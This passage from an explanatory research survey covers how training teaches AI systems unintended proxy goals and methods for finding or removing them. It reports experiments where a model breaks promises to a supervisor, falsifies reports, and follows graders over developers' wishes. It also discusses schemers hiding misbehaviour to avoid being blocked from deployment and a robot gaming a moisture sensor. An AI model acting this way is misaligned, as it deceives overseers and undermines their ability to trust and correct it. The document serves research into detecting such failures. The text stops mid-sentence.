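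Højmark and colleagues then replaced coding style with a choice between honesty and finishing a task. The model needed a restricted tool to finish, and it could get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One copy learned that graders reward finishing the task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, while the other learned the reverse.

The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed graders reward finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed they reward honesty. The early version's figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, or from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. The gap was also small for the early version and large for the late version in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

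The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before fine-tuning on the documents, so learning that graders reward finishing the task changed little. Perhaps it had already assumed this. Learning that graders reward honesty made it keep its promise in most cases, even though the documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished. Both copies of the early version broke their promises less often after fine-tuning, probably because so much text about honesty made honesty more salient.

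These results come from one training run of one model family, mostly on short tasks, and may not apply to the released o3, which had further training. The rates also come from a single fine-tuning run per condition. When the researchers repeated one condition five times on a smaller model, the final rates ranged from 82% to 86%. This suggests that chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain a 78-point gap. But the repeated runs shared most of their documents, so fully independent runs might vary more.

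A gap near zero is harder to interpret than a large one. Some models recalled the taught preferences when asked directly but not during a task, so a small gap might mean only that the teaching had failed. The method could also stop working if more capable models recognise that someone has implanted a belief and hide how they would otherwise act on it.

### Approval as an end or as a means

A counterfactual test on a belief, like the test with the repainted door, doesn't show why behaviour depends on that belief. The evidence here covers more than one cue, since the late version of o3 followed the grader over its developers' stated wishes on several coding styles and on honesty. But a model might seek approval for its own sake, or so that training leaves some other goal unchanged. Either model would follow the grader in these experiments, and Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately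 includes both.

The experiments don't settle Turner's question either, because they never put completing a task in conflict with receiving the reward. A model that treats the grader's standards as part of the task could show a large gap even if the score the grader records isn't one of its objectives.

Mallen discusses a test that could provide some of the missing evidence. Developers would truthfully offer a model full control of its own weights and training process inside an isolated container, then see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that wants only reward in the current episode would lose nothing by accepting, whereas a schemer has a reason to refuse, because developers who saw it misbehave might not deploy it. Developers would learn little from a refusal, since a model that doesn't care about reward would also refuse, as might a reward-seeker that suspects a trick.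 If developers then trained models not to take the offer, reward-seekers might learn to disbelieve it.

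## Listing candidate proxies from the environment, the data and the reward

In the game experiments, the researchers built or picked the correlation themselves, so they knew which proxy to test. Designers of a new training run have to find candidate proxies first. They can draw on their own knowledge of the task, statistics from the training data, suggestions from a language model, or the internal representations of the system they are about to train.

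### Drawing the task's causal graph

If two features of a task are correlated for a reason other than chance, usually one affects the other or something else affects both. Designers who can draw the task's causal graph can therefore list as candidate proxies all the nodes that affect the reward, are affected by it, or share a cause with it.

Suppose a robot waters potted plants in a greenhouse. The designers want moist soil, and they give a reward of 1 for each pot whose moisture sensor reads above 40% in the evening. At 8 a.m. a timer switches on the lamps and starts a pump that fills the robot's tank. A screen on the wall shows the total reward. The main chain is

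timer → full tank → water poured → moist soil → sensor reading → reward → total on screen

The graph also has arrows from visiting a pot to pouring water, from the timer to the lamps, and from moist soil to dark soil. For each marked node, the designers look for a distinguishing case, either by blocking the arrow between the node and moist soil or by giving the node another cause.

| Candidate proxy | Relation to reward | Case that separates it from moist soil |
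|---|---|---|
| Visiting pots | Upstream | The robot arrives with an empty tank |
| Water poured | Upstream | The pot is cracked and drains at once |
| Sensor reading | Upstream | The sensor is in a glass of water |
| Total on screen | Downstream | Someone types in a higher total |
| Dark soil | Shares a cause | The pot contains dry, dark compost |
| Lamps on | Shares a cause | The lamps are on but the pump is broken |

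The designers could add most of these cases to the training set to weaken the proxy. Adding the sensor case would strengthen it, because the reward depends on the sensor reading and a robot that dipped the sensor in water would be rewarded. For that case, the designers would have to change the reward.

The graph takes little effort to draw and can be used before any training data exists. But it contains only what the designers thought to include, and they would probably leave out anything that is the same in every training greenhouse, such as clay pots. The graph also doesn't rank the candidates, and in a tightly connected task nearly every feature may qualify as one.

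Filtering the data can create a correlation that the graph doesn't show. Suppose the robot learns from 100 recordings of pots. Half the pots contain ferns, and half the pots with ferns and half of those without end up moist. The designers keep a recording only if the pot ended up moist or contained a fern, which removes 25 recordings. All 25 remaining pots without ferns are moist, compared with 25 of the 50 with ferns. In the recordings that remain, the absence of a fern guarantees reward, although no arrow connects the type of plant to the watering. Designers who filter their data should therefore add a node for whether a recording was kept, and treat everything that affects it as a candidate proxy.

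### Regressing preferences on features

A causal graph is much harder to draw for a conversation with a language model. But developers often have a large set of preference data, in which people choose between two responses to the same prompt. They can use the choices to train a reward model, which predicts what people prefer and supplies the reward for further training, or they can train the language model on the choices directly. Either way, any feature more common in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones is a candidate proxy.

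A logistic regression can measure how strongly a feature predicts the choice:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here z is how much more of the feature response A has than response B, and ℓ is the difference in their lengths. The model includes ℓ because people often prefer longer responses, and β would otherwise partly reflect the effect of length for features that are common in long responses. A positive β means responses with more of the feature are more likely to be chosen over responses of the same length. If α is 0, β is 0.5 and the responses are equally long, a response with one more unit of the feature than the other has a 62% chance of being chosen.

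Researchers first ran regressions on named features that they already suspected of being proxies. Sharma and co-authors' 2023 paper studied sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and other studies looked at length and overconfidence. These regressions are easy to interpret, but they can't reveal a feature that nobody thought to include.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, get the features from the data instead. They convert each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active features. It has 32 features for each dataset, and about four are active for any one pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is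 very active and describes how the responses differ. Another model applies the description to 300 pairs that weren't used to write it, and the researchers drop the feature if these judgements don't correlate with its activity. They then run the regression on the remaining features.

The researchers applied this to seven datasets. On LMArena, a site where users choose between chatbots' responses, refusing a request was associated with a win rate 31 percentage points lower, controlling for length, while headings, lists and bold text were associated with one 19 points higher. In HH-RLHF, a dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question was associated with a win rate 14 points lower. A model trained on those comparisons might learn to sound certain even when it doesn't know the answer.

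On average, the 32 features achieved 67% of the improvement over chance that a fine-tuned reward model achieved in predicting people's choices. The remaining third must come from something that the reward model can use and the list omits, which could include further proxies.

The method also can't measure preferences about a feature that never differs between the two responses in a pair. If both responses always give equally religious advice, for example, the choices contain no evidence about whether people prefer religious or secular advice. Movva and colleagues call the features that do vary a dataset's "measurable preferences". Developers can list these before paying anyone to compare responses, and generate more varied responses if an important feature is missing.

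Pooling datasets can hide a preference that each of them contains. Flippant jokes were associated with a higher win rate on Reddit and LMArena but a lower one in HH-RLHF. In a mixture of the three, these effects could partly cancel, leaving an average near zero. A model that can tell the contexts apart could still learn to joke in some and avoid jokes in others, so a regression on the whole mixture might miss a feature that has a strong effect in each dataset.

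### Asking a language model for candidates

A language model can also propose features. Developers show it pairs of high-reward and low-reward outputs, ask what distinguishes them, merge similar answers, and have a model check each proposal on other pairs. Inverse Constitutional AI, a method by Findeis and co-authors, applies a similar process to human preferences. A language model generates principles that could explain individual choices, and the method clusters these principles and ranks them by how they perform when a model applies them to the data.

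The check needs new pairs because many explanations can fit a few examples. Suppose the model sees five pairs. A feature that appears in exactly one response of each pair, but is unrelated to the choice, has a 1 in 32 chance of appearing in all five chosen responses. Out of 1,000 such features, about 31 would fit all five pairs, and a language model could write a convincing description of any of them.

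Movva and colleagues compared Inverse Constitutional AI, in which a language model proposes features, with their own method, which uses an autoencoder. They took the top ten features from each method on each of five datasets. In separate regressions, 28 of the language model's 50 features were statistically significant, compared with 43 of the autoencoder's 50. When they put both sets into the same regression, the numbers fell to 21 and 34. The language model's features did better in the joint regression on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, with 8 significant features against 4. The test penalises overlapping features, and Movva and colleagues were testing their own method, so the results may not show which method is better for every purpose.

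The language model's proposals tended to be general, such as "addresses the user's request with creativity and clarity". A description like that is of limited use for finding proxies, even if it predicts people's choices, because it is close to what the designers want and doesn't suggest a case where the two would differ. The model missed the preferences for unsafe responses and heavy formatting on LMArena. It also tended to miss narrower patterns, such as a preference against luxury recommendations in Community Alignment, a dataset of values-related conversations. A language model asked to explain a choice may favour reasons that people would give, but the designers need features that predict the choice without being good reasons for it.

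Language models can also name features inside the reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) has GPT-4o describe what the texts that activate each feature have in common, and sorts the features by whether their activity correlates positively or negatively with human preference. One positive feature responds to structured analysis in calculations and programming, and another to ethical considerations such as privacy. This sorting helps developers understand the reward model, but a feature that people like isn't necessarily a problem. To find a bias, developers would also have to look for features that raise the reward model's score without making people more likely to prefer the response.

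### Reading the learner's own representations

The methods so far describe the data in terms that people or a separate model would use. The system being trained may represent the data differently, as the maze agents did when they responded to separate colour channels. Developers can instead run the training data through that system before the next stage of training and record its activations, the numbers its internal units produce.

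If the developers already suspect a trait, they can look for a direction that corresponds to it. Persona vectors, which Chen and co-authors introduced in 2025, are directions of this kind. The recipe needs responses that show a trait, such as flattery, and neutral responses. The direction v is the difference between the average activations:

v = mean(h for responses with the trait) − mean(h for neutral responses)

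Here h is a response's list of activations, and the dot product of h and v is the response's score for the trait. If the chosen responses in a dataset score higher on average than the rejected ones, training on the dataset may strengthen the trait. Sorting by score also shows which examples are responsible.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tested directions like these on planted traits. They altered about 5% of a language model's training data to show a trait such as cheerfulness, overconfidence or a habit of mentioning goblins, then tried several ways of using the directions to stop the model from learning it. Removing individual flagged words worked less reliably for broad traits such as cheerfulness than for mentions of goblins, which is unsurprising because a trait like overconfidence may depend on a whole paragraph. This kind of screen also covers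 only the traits for which someone has made a direction.

Bhalla and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's own activations to find traits that nobody had named. They studied Dolci, an open dataset with about 260,000 preference pairs, and an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 that had not yet trained on those pairs. The autoencoder had about 65,000 features. Many were too narrow to be useful alone, so the researchers grouped features that tended to be active together into 814 concepts.

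They then sorted the preference pairs into 512 topics according to which concepts appeared in either response. They deliberately ignored whether a concept was in the chosen or the rejected response, because otherwise they would have been sorting by the very difference they wanted to test. For each pair and concept, they calculated

u = share of the concept's features found only in the chosen response − share found only in the rejected response

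and, for each combination of topic and concept,

Δ = average u within the topic − average u in all other topics

Subtracting the average for other topics removes differences that appear across the whole dataset, such as chosen responses being longer. Suppose the concept is refusal and the topic is weapons. If u averages −0.20 for weapons and 0.05 for other topics, Δ is −0.25, which suggests that the data favours less refusal on weapons.

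To test the predictions, the researchers trained the model on Dolci with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model using pairs of chosen and rejected responses, and compared its responses before and after. The predicted changes in the concepts accounted for about 90% of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9). This is a strong result, but the test prompts also came from Dolci, so it is weaker evidence about behaviour on unfamiliar prompts.

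The screen found that parts of Dolci teach the model to comply with unsafe requests, which no one would expect from a summary of Dolci's purpose. After training, the model did refuse harmful requests less often on standard safety tests.

Bhalla and colleagues also ran the analysis in the other direction, starting with the content of the prompts and checking how chosen responses differed from rejected ones. This found narrower patterns: flattering people who asked speculative physics questions, writing fan fiction on questionable themes, recognising which benchmark a question came from, and adding links, almost always made up, to responses on sensitive topics. All four behaviours became more common after training. But the predictions were less accurate overall, with an R² of 0.58. Many of the prompt groups each contained only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs, which may be too few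 to change the model noticeably.

Screening only the latest dataset can find a pattern but miss its main source, as the fan fiction shows. When the researchers removed the examples they had found, training still made the behaviour somewhat more common. They then screened the data from the model's earlier fine-tuning and found a much larger group of similar examples. They suspect that the model had already learned the behaviour and that other, related preference pairs strengthened it.

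The researchers also set aside the 5% of Dolci pairs with the least activity in the autoencoder, about 13,000, because they couldn't assign them reliably to topics. The autoencoder reproduced 83% of the variation in the model's activations on Dolci, so some of what the model represents may not correspond to any feature on the list. Because the autoencoder was trained before DPO, it would not contain a feature that the model first develops during DPO.

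### Counting false alarms

A screen that tests thousands of features will flag many that have no effect. At the usual 5% threshold, a feature with no effect has a 5% chance of being flagged. If developers screen 10,000 such features, they should expect

10,000 × 0.05 = 500

false alarms. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which statisticians call the Bonferroni correction, lowers it to 0.000005 and the expected number of false alarms to 0.05. But the correction also makes weak effects hard to detect.

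For example, suppose a feature appears in one response of each of 2,500 pairs, and people choose that response 53% of the time instead of 50%. By chance, the observed share typically varies by about 1 percentage point, so the real effect is about 3 times the noise. The 5% threshold requires an observed effect 1.96 times the noise, so the screen will detect the feature about 85% of the time. The corrected threshold requires 4.56 times the noise, which reduces the chance of detection to about 6%. With 10,000 pairs, that chance rises to about 92%.

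Weak effects matter because they can accumulate during training. A reward model that learns a 3-point preference for a feature applies it to every response, and a language model trained against that reward model can keep increasing the feature as long as the score rises.

Retesting the flagged features on new data is often a good compromise. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 features have the weak effect just described and the other 9,900 have none. The 5% threshold flags about 85 real effects and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of the flags are correct. If the developers retest the 580 flagged features on another 2,500 pairs at the same threshold, about 72 real effects and 25 false ones remain. If they had instead used the corrected threshold on the first dataset alone, they would have found about 6 real effects.

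These calculations assume that the pairs are independent, but training data often contains many examples made from one template. Suppose each pair in a dataset has three near-identical copies. The true noise is then twice what the test assumes, and a feature with no effect has about a 33% chance of being flagged at the 5% threshold. With 10,000 such features, the test would flag about 3,300 by mistake.

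The analysis of Dolci compared 512 topics with 814 concepts, or 416,768 combinations. A 5% significance threshold would flag about 20,800 of them even if none had a real effect. Bhalla and colleagues instead split the data in half and kept a combination only if Δ had the same sign in both halves. This test alone is lenient, because the signs agree by chance about half the time. The researchers therefore rank the combinations by the smaller of the two effects, so the top ones have large effects in both halves, and have a person inspect the examples. This makes sense for a list of candidates, where a false alarm wastes some of the reader's time but doesn't change the model.

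A shorter list has fewer false alarms. With only 32 features, Movva and colleagues can apply the Bonferroni correction without losing much statistical power. They report that larger autoencoders mostly produced redundant features on their datasets, though they expect more varied datasets to need more features.

### From a correlation to a counterfactual test

A correlation that holds up on new data may still have a misleading explanation. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the prompts, so the people comparing responses seem to have been rejecting those that went off topic. The win rate alone could be misread as a sign that these people didn't care about the environment, although 75% of them described their politics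 as centre or left-leaning.

The correlation is still a reason to put sustainability on the list. A model can learn from a correlation whatever its cause, and might avoid mentioning sustainability even to someone who asks about it. The regression can't show whether a particular model has learned this, but developers could check with a counterfactual test. They would take prompts where sustainability is relevant, write pairs of responses that differ only in whether they discuss it, and compare the reward model's scores.

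Jia and Wu propose a similar audit for labels and scores that appear in a model's input. Auditors list the fields the model can see, measure how well each predicts the training target, and start with the most predictive. They then move or remove each field while keeping the task the same. They report accuracy without the field, accuracy when the field points to a wrong answer, and how often the model follows it. In Jia and Wu's "(Reward: 5)" experiments, accuracy without the field would not have revealed the problem.

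The audit should also include variations on each candidate, because a model can learn a broader proxy than the one an auditor would list. A model that Jia and Wu trained with "(Reward: 5)" followed a misplaced quality label on 80% of questions and a misplaced star rating on 91%, though it had seen neither in that training. An instruction to ignore the annotation barely helped, since two models still followed it on 97% and 100% of questions.

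Testing candidate proxies one at a time can miss how they interact. One model followed the reward annotation only about 14% of the time when the annotation was on a wrong option and the correct option was tagged "(Correct answer)". An auditor who tested only inputs with both might have concluded that the reward annotation was harmless.

Most features of ordinary writing are harder to isolate than an annotation, which is easy to move without changing anything else. Deleting the expressions of doubt from a response also makes it shorter and may change what it claims. Bhalla and colleagues ran into a related problem when they tried to stop a model from learning one kind of formatting, such as bold text or emojis. Their interventions usually reduced other kinds as well, which suggests that many of them were acting on a general formatting style. Anyone editing a response to test one feature should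 therefore measure whether the edit has changed the others on the list.

Developers can also change the training data and see whether the resulting model changes. Movva and colleagues did this with the LMArena votes against refusals. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, users had often chosen an unsafe response over a refusal, so they reversed the choices in those pairs. A reward model trained on the original votes picked the safe response in 8.9% of safety tests, where guessing would score 25%. A model trained with 1,000 pairs reversed scored 46.2%, with no significant loss on other tests.

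Compared with the regression, this is much better evidence that the flagged votes were making the reward model less safe. It doesn't show which feature the reward model had learned from them, because the chosen responses both avoided refusing and contained unsafe material. In a separate analysis, the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal, and users still preferred sexual content, so the votes reflect more than a dislike of refusals. Developers could separate the two features by testing the reward model on refusals of harmless requests, where there is no unsafe response to prefer.

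## Removing proxies that nobody has listed

The screening methods in the last section all produce a list of features, and designers can't test a feature that isn't on the list. Another approach is to look for cases where different goals that fit the training data would lead to different behaviour, which doesn't require naming any of the goals. Suppose two networks have learned to predict reward in mazes where every door is red. If they predict different rewards for a picture of a red box, a person should look at that picture, even if nobody had thought of colour as a candidate proxy.

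Some researchers have developed this idea by training several hypotheses on the same data and pushing them to make different predictions about new cases, so that a person can choose between them. Others train a single agent and use an adversary, an algorithm that picks the training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result.

### Training hypotheses to disagree

Training several networks separately usually doesn't produce different hypotheses, because the networks tend to learn the same easy feature. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposes a method called DivDis that makes the hypotheses differ. It uses labelled source data, in which several features predict the label, and unlabelled target data, in which those features don't always occur together. In the paper's running example, the source images show cows on grass and camels on sand,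 while the target images include some cows on sand.

The network has shared layers that process the image and several output layers, called heads, that each make their own prediction. Training minimises

Σ L_label(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ L_mix(fᵢ)

where fᵢ is the prediction of head i, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each term. L_label is a head's error on the source data. L_MI is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the target data, which measures how much one prediction reveals about the other. L_mix penalises a head whose target predictions contain an unexpected mix of labels, such as one that calls every new animal a cow.

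Rewarding disagreement alone would not work, because a head and its exact opposite disagree about every image but use the same feature. Minimising mutual information favours heads that use different features. Suppose the four combinations of animal and background are equally common in the target data. A head that uses the animal and a head that uses the background agree on half the images, and neither prediction gives any information about the other, so their mutual information is 0. Two identical heads have a mutual information of 1 bit, and so do a head and its opposite.

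A person then has to supply the information that the source data lacks. Lee and colleagues ask for labels on the target images where the heads disagree most, then keep the head that gets the most right. Labelling random images also works but takes more labels, because the heads agree on many of them. A person can also choose a head without any new labels by looking at which part of a source image each one relies on.

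Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on the paired images of digits and vehicles, where standard networks had relied entirely on the digits. One head learned to use the digit and the other learned to use the vehicle, and a single label was enough to pick the vehicle head. DivDis was more than 75% accurate on target images, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

Another experiment used photographs in which every waterbird in the source data appeared against water and every landbird against land. A two-headed DivDis network was right 82.4% of the time on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. An ordinary pair of networks scored 34.8%, and using labels to choose the better of the two only raised this to 36.0%. Labels therefore help little unless training has first made the hypotheses differ. Once it has, very few labels may be needed. DivDis with 4 target labels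 did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128.

The results were less impressive on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the misleading correlation was imperfect. DivDis scored 55.0% on the hardest group, while a rival method scored 81.1% after the researchers tuned its settings using group labels. Without those labels, the rival fell to 40.6%, while DivDis still scored 55.0%. DivDis was therefore better only when nobody had identified the groups in advance, as happens when a proxy is not on the designers' list.

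*Agree to Disagree* (2022) uses a similar approach, training models that agree on the training data but disagree on new data. Both methods need a separate set of unlabelled new data. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) aims to remove this requirement. OOD means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data.

### Two hypotheses about a coin

Armstrong and colleagues applied this approach to reinforcement learning in CoinRun, where an agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end later runs past coins in other places. Their algorithm, ACE, formed its two hypotheses about the reward from rewarded and unrewarded images in the training levels and from images of 50 new levels, which the agent explored without reward. A person then picked the coin hypothesis, and the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on new levels with that hypothesis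 as its reward.

The researchers also trained a "prudent" agent that maximised the average of the two hypotheses, so nobody had to choose between them. The table compares both agents with the standard agent and the simple program described earlier.

| Agent | Human choice | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Simple program that moves right | None | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | None | 59.13% |
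| Prudent ACE agent | None | 65.42% |
| ACE agent with the chosen hypothesis | One choice between two images | 71.70% |

In one level, the ACE agent turned back for the coin while the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall, which suggests that the ACE agent was pursuing the coin. It still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. Armstrong and colleagues don't report how often a skilled player seeking the coin would succeed, so it is hard to tell how many of these misses were failures of skill. The prudent agent's compromise is reasonable when an agent can satisfy both hypotheses, but much less useful when satisfying one rules out the other.

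The 2023 paper doesn't give ACE's training objective, because the algorithm was proprietary. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) presents ACE as a method based on selective disagreement.

### Choosing levels by regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues train only one policy and change which levels it trains on. They score each level by the policy's regret, which is the best achievable return minus the policy's own return:

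G(π, level) = max V(π′, level) − V(π, level)

V is the expected return under the true goal, and the maximum is over all policies π′.

Suppose a mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, with a discount factor of 0.999 per step, and has learned to go to the top left corner and stay there. If the cheese is in the corner, the mouse takes the best route and its regret is zero. If the cheese is 20 steps away in another part of the maze, the best return is 0.999¹⁹, or about 0.98, but the mouse gets nothing, so its regret is about 0.98.

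A mouse trained on random levels loses little by ignoring such levels when they are rare. An adversary that looks for the highest regret would keep choosing them, however rare they were, until the mouse learned to go to the cheese, and the adversary doesn't need to know that the mouse is heading for the corner.

Formally, training looks for the policy that minimises the highest regret an adversary can find:

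min over π of max over Λ of G(π, Λ)

Here Λ is a mixture of levels, and G(π, Λ) is the average regret over that mixture. If the agent can observe everything relevant about a level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum has an average regret of at most ε on every mixture, including the one in deployment. The same theorem therefore covers every proxy, including those nobody has listed, as long as the adversary can choose from all the levels that might occur in deployment.

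The guarantee is weaker when the agent can't observe everything. Suppose the cheese is behind one of two identical doors. Even the best policy will sometimes open the wrong door first, so some regret is unavoidable. Training then doesn't reward the agent for reducing regret in other levels below that amount, so the agent could still pursue a proxy in those levels.

Many of the levels with the lowest return are impossible. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues had the adversary choose levels by lowest return, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of its levels in most of their training setups, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. The agents failed to learn even the ordinary task. An impossible level has zero regret, because no policy could do better there.

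### How rare the distinguishing levels could be

The researchers built three games on 13-by-13 grids, based on the earlier maze and keys-and-chests experiments. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. The last column gives the approximate share at which training on randomly drawn levels stopped producing misgeneralization.

| Game | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed by random training |
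|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

Below these shares, the randomly trained agents still did well on ordinary levels and pursued the proxy on distinguishing ones, so they had kept their skills.

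Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared random training with two regret-based methods. Robust prioritized level replay draws levels from the same source as random training, estimates the agent's regret on each, and stores the 4,096 with the highest regret. The agent trains only on stored levels. ACCEL also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and keeps the edited levels that have high regret. In the main experiments, these edits could make variations of a distinguishing level but couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

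Both methods require knowing the best achievable return on each level. In some runs, the researchers computed it with a program that solved the level exactly. In others, they used the highest return the agent had achieved on that level, which is more realistic because designers rarely have an exact solution.

In the corner game, every regret-based method prevented misgeneralization when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while random training needed 10%. ACCEL with exact solutions was robust in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, the smallest being one in 100,000.

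Training longer on random levels was a poor substitute for regret-based training. In the dish game, with 0.1% distinguishing levels, random training gradually stopped producing misgeneralization after 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. The regret-based methods took about twice as long per training step because they also had to evaluate levels for the store, but that extra time is small compared with running more than seven times as many steps.

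Regret-based training also reduced the effect of making a proxy easier to detect. In the dish game, the agent received the cheese's position in one grid of numbers and the dish's position in six. When the researchers encoded the dish in only one grid, all the methods were fairly robust, even with few distinguishing levels. Extra grids made random training much more likely to produce an agent that followed the dish but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

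However, in keys and chests, ACCEL with the realistic estimate did worse than random training, probably because an agent rarely gets a high return by chance when there are few chests. Suppose the best possible return on a level is close to 3, but the agent has never got more than 1 and now gets 1. Its regret is about 2, but the estimate is 0, so the adversary drops the level just when the agent most needs to train on it.

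The researchers also tested agents in one maze with the cheese placed in 122 different positions. Agents trained with the more advanced methods succeeded at more of the positions, but some still failed at particular ones. An average over random levels could easily hide such a failure.

### What designers still have to supply

An adversary can only choose levels its generator can produce. The regret-based methods in the main experiments failed when the share of distinguishing levels was zero. ACCEL succeeded with a share of zero in a separate experiment, where its edits could move the cheese anywhere. Designers could have allowed those edits without identifying the corner as a proxy, but they would still have had to make the cheese's position adjustable.

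In effect, designers replace a list of proxies with a list of things the generator can vary. This list is easier to write, because they don't have to guess which feature the agent will learn. It can still be incomplete. If no setting controls the lighting, for example, the adversary can't discover that an agent depends on it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that designers can train an agent on distinguishing levels once they find them, and suggest using simulators and learned models of the world to cover a wide range of situations. In their experiments, they knew the proxies and built the level generators around them, so the results don't show how often a generator built without that knowledge would be varied enough.

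DivDis depends on its unlabelled data in much the same way. If every cow in the target images is on grass, nothing in the data would lead the heads to separate animal from background. If only 10% of the images show an animal on the "wrong" background, and cows and camels are equally common, a head that classifies by animal will agree 90% of the time with one that classifies by background, and their mutual information will be about 0.53 bits. Training penalizes mutual information, so it could push the heads away from the two hypotheses the designers want to compare.

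*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* tested how much such choices matter. The best learning algorithm depended on the unlabelled data, and using the second-best one lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points in standard experiments. Adding more hypotheses did not solve the problem in practice. This is a serious limitation because a person can only choose from the hypotheses the method has produced. If one head has learned "red" and the other "at the end of a corridor", labels will identify the better proxy, but neither head recognises doors.

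Regret-based training also requires the true reward to be correct in the distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold, since a reward function is especially likely to be wrong in unusual cases. The adversary could then reinforce the error by choosing levels where the reward is wrong. In the greenhouse example, the robot can earn the reward by dipping the moisture sensor in a glass of water. If its tank were empty and it left the sensor alone, it would have high regret. The adversary would therefore keep choosing levels with an empty tank, and training would teach the robot to dip the sensor.

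Designers who lack a reliable reward for new levels could use another source of judgement, such as a language model. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used GPT-4 to supervise a maze agent trained with the cheese in or near the corner. They described the setup, showed GPT-4 examples of the agent's behaviour, and asked how the agent's goal might fail to generalize. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the setup did not distinguish the cheese from its location.

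The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places and had GPT-4 compare 1,800 pairs of runs. They trained a reward model on its preferences and used that model to continue training the agent in the original mazes. Compared with the game's own reward, this improved results on the test mazes for seven sizes of the region where the cheese could appear in training, and made little difference for three others. The method did not help when the cheese was always in the same place. GPT-4 named the proxy, so the method is partly a way of listing candidates, but the results show that a model's judgements can sometimes substitute for a missing reward.

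### Language-model training

The regret experiments used small agents trained from scratch in mazes. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a language task, in which a classifier judges how two sentences are related, so the method is not limited to images. But such a classifier doesn't pursue goals over many steps the way a language-model agent might.

DivDis may be easier to adapt to language models than regret-based training. Developers could train several reward models on the same preference data, train them to score new responses differently, and ask people to judge the responses whose scores differ most. Regret-based training would need a generator of realistic tasks, a grader that is reliable even on strange tasks, and an estimate of the best achievable score, which nobody knows for most open-ended requests. Using the highest score so far as that estimate could repeat the failure in keys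 and chests, because regret would appear low on a task the model has never done well.

*UNMASK* (2026) has a language model read training texts without their labels and propose surface patterns that aren't logically necessary for the task, each with a short piece of code that checks whether a text contains the pattern. The code makes the proposed patterns easy to test, but *UNMASK* is still a method for listing them.

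*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) comes closer to removing proxies that nobody has named. It describes how misleading correlations enter a model during fine-tuning and how to remove them while keeping the underlying factors, and it reports better results than previous methods on real-world fine-tuning tasks. One test used medical texts from research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave more broadly. Success on that test would show that the method can prevent an unwanted change in behaviour, which is useful even if the model never pursued the correlated feature as a goal.

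## Why the list falls short in complex real-world training

Post-training, which turns a pretrained language model into an assistant, usually combines fine-tuning on example responses with reinforcement learning. The training data comes from many sources, such as coding questions, maths problems and harmful requests that the model should refuse. Each source has its own vocabulary and formatting, so the mixture contains unintended correlations. A list of candidate proxies may be too long to check. It may also leave out features that have no name, features that can't vary on their own, features that the model will only later be able to detect, and habits that one stage of training passes to the next.

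### Many features and far more combinations

A model can respond to a combination of features even if it ignores each of them separately. With 1,000 features, there are

1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs

1,000 × 999 × 998 / 6 = 166,167,000 triples

and this counts only combinations in which every feature is present. If developers tested every triple at the usual 5% threshold, they should expect about 8.3 million false alarms even if none had an effect. The data for each combination also becomes scarce. If each feature appears independently in a tenth of 940,000 training examples, a given triple appears in about 940 of them, and a given set of five in about 9.

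In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) avoid testing every combination by starting from a model's behaviour. The title refers to models learning unintended correlations from separate chunks of post-training data. For example, when asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Some feature of the question seems to have triggered a habit of contradicting the user, which would be useful if the user were wrong.

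Their search tool, SURF, needs a written description of a behaviour and of when it is out of place. SURF draws up to five attributes from a large pool, such as "the query contains technical content", and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. The model under test responds, and another language model scores the response from 0 to 100 for how clearly the behaviour is out of place. In the next round, SURF draws each attribute a with a probability proportional to

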